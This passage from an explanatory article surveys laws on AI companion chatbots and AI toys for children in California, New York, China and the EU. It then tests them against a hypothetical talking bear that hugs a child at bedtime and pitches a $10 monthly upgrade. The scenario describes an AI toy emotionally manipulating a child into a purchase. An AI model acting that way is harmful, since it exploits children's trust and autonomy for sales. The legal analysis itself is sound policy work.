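California also rejected a measure aimed more directly at manipulation. As first introduced, the LEAD for Kids Act would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Legislators narrowed the bill, but the governor still vetoed it in October 2025. In New York, proposals that could affect AI toys were still advancing in June 2026, according to The Genius of Play's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026).

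Five Chinese government agencies issued rules, in force since 15 July 2026, for services that simulate human personality and engage users in continuous emotional interaction. The rules prohibit content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Duball adds in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply.

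The Chinese draft covered emotional interaction through text, images, audio, video "or other means", according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). That phrase is broad enough to include a hug, though a regulator could read the final rules more narrowly. Makers may also have to follow separate ethics-review measures, which require experts to review certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins.

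Toy safety rules have traditionally dealt with physical dangers. The current EU directive requires that a toy's surfaces never get hot or cold enough to injure a child, and covers hazards such as trapped fingers and toxic chemicals. The mandatory American toy standard, ASTM F963, concentrates on hazards such as choking, sharp edges and overheating. A new EU regulation, which also covers risks to children's mental health, entered into force in January 2026 but will not apply until August 2030.

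Technical standards add few binding requirements for companies. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers physical hazards, and its 2014 edition excludes robot toys. IEEE 7014, published in 2024, is more relevant because it concerns the ethics of systems that detect or simulate emotion, but it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### A bear that hugs a child and sells an upgrade

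Suppose a company sells a talking bear for eight-year-olds, with a heater and motorised arms. At bedtime the bear hugs its owner for ten seconds, then mentions that it could tell longer stories if the family paid $10 a month.

| Rule | Does it reach the words? | Does it reach the hug? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only if significant harm is likely | Only as part of a technique that meets the same test |
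| EU law on unfair commercial practices | Yes, if the bear directly urges the child to buy | Possibly, as undue influence |
| EU toy safety directive | No | Yes, for burns and other injuries |
| California's SB 243 | Not the sales pitch | No |
| California's toy ban, from January 2027 | Indirectly, by banning the sale of the bear | Indirectly, in the same way |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Yes, for some kinds of sales pitch | Not by name |
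| China's rules | Possibly, as content that promotes harmful habits | Unclear |
| IEEE 7014 | As voluntary guidance | As voluntary guidance |

Much depends on how the bear words the offer. Under Adam's Law, the bear may not suggest that the child must pay for the two of them to stay friends. An offer of longer stories doesn't threaten the friendship, so that provision would probably not apply. The law's advertising rules might. If they do, the company would have to label the offer clearly as an advertisement and could not target it using what the child had told the bear. European consumer law, which predates AI companions, is stricter in one respect. It bans advertising that includes a "direct exhortation" to children to buy something or to persuade their parents to, whether or not anyone suffers significant harm. A company could try to comply by having the bear mention the upgrade without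 urging anyone to buy it.

The hug is harder to classify. California defines artificial intelligence by outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so a movement can count as something the chatbot does, at least if one system controls both the speech and the arms. Some provisions of Adam's Law could therefore apply to touch. Tightening the arms when the child tries to get up might count as discouraging a break, and hugging the child whenever they cry might count as encouraging them to rely on the bear for emotional support. But a whimper from the bear is probably not a "claim" to have emotions, and a friendly hug before a sales pitch fits none of the listed prohibitions.

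Adam's Law defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice that substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy. A manipulative hug would fit that definition well, but the law prohibits dark patterns only in the interface for safety features and parental controls.

Enforcement would fall mainly to public prosecutors. A family claiming financial harm under Adam's Law must have lost more than $1,000 per child, and at $10 a month, losses would take over eight years to reach that amount. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so a prohibited sales pitch that reached 10,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $50 million.

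No rule in the table specifically addresses the timing of the hug. The EU's general bans could cover it, but a regulator would have to show that the hug helped to distort the child's decision. Under the AI Act, the regulator would also have to show that significant harm was likely. The regulator's most direct evidence would be the fragile result about the English course, and the company's lawyers could cite in response the experiment in which a robot's hand on the shoulder did not increase donations.

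A robot that never speaks could escape most of these rules, and would probably fall outside all three Californian laws because it has no natural language interface. Such a robot might nuzzle a child and then lead them to a tablet that shows a purchase screen. A rule against selling during or just after physical contact would cover both the robot and the bear. A regulator could enforce it from the machine's logs without proving how the hug affected the child's judgement.
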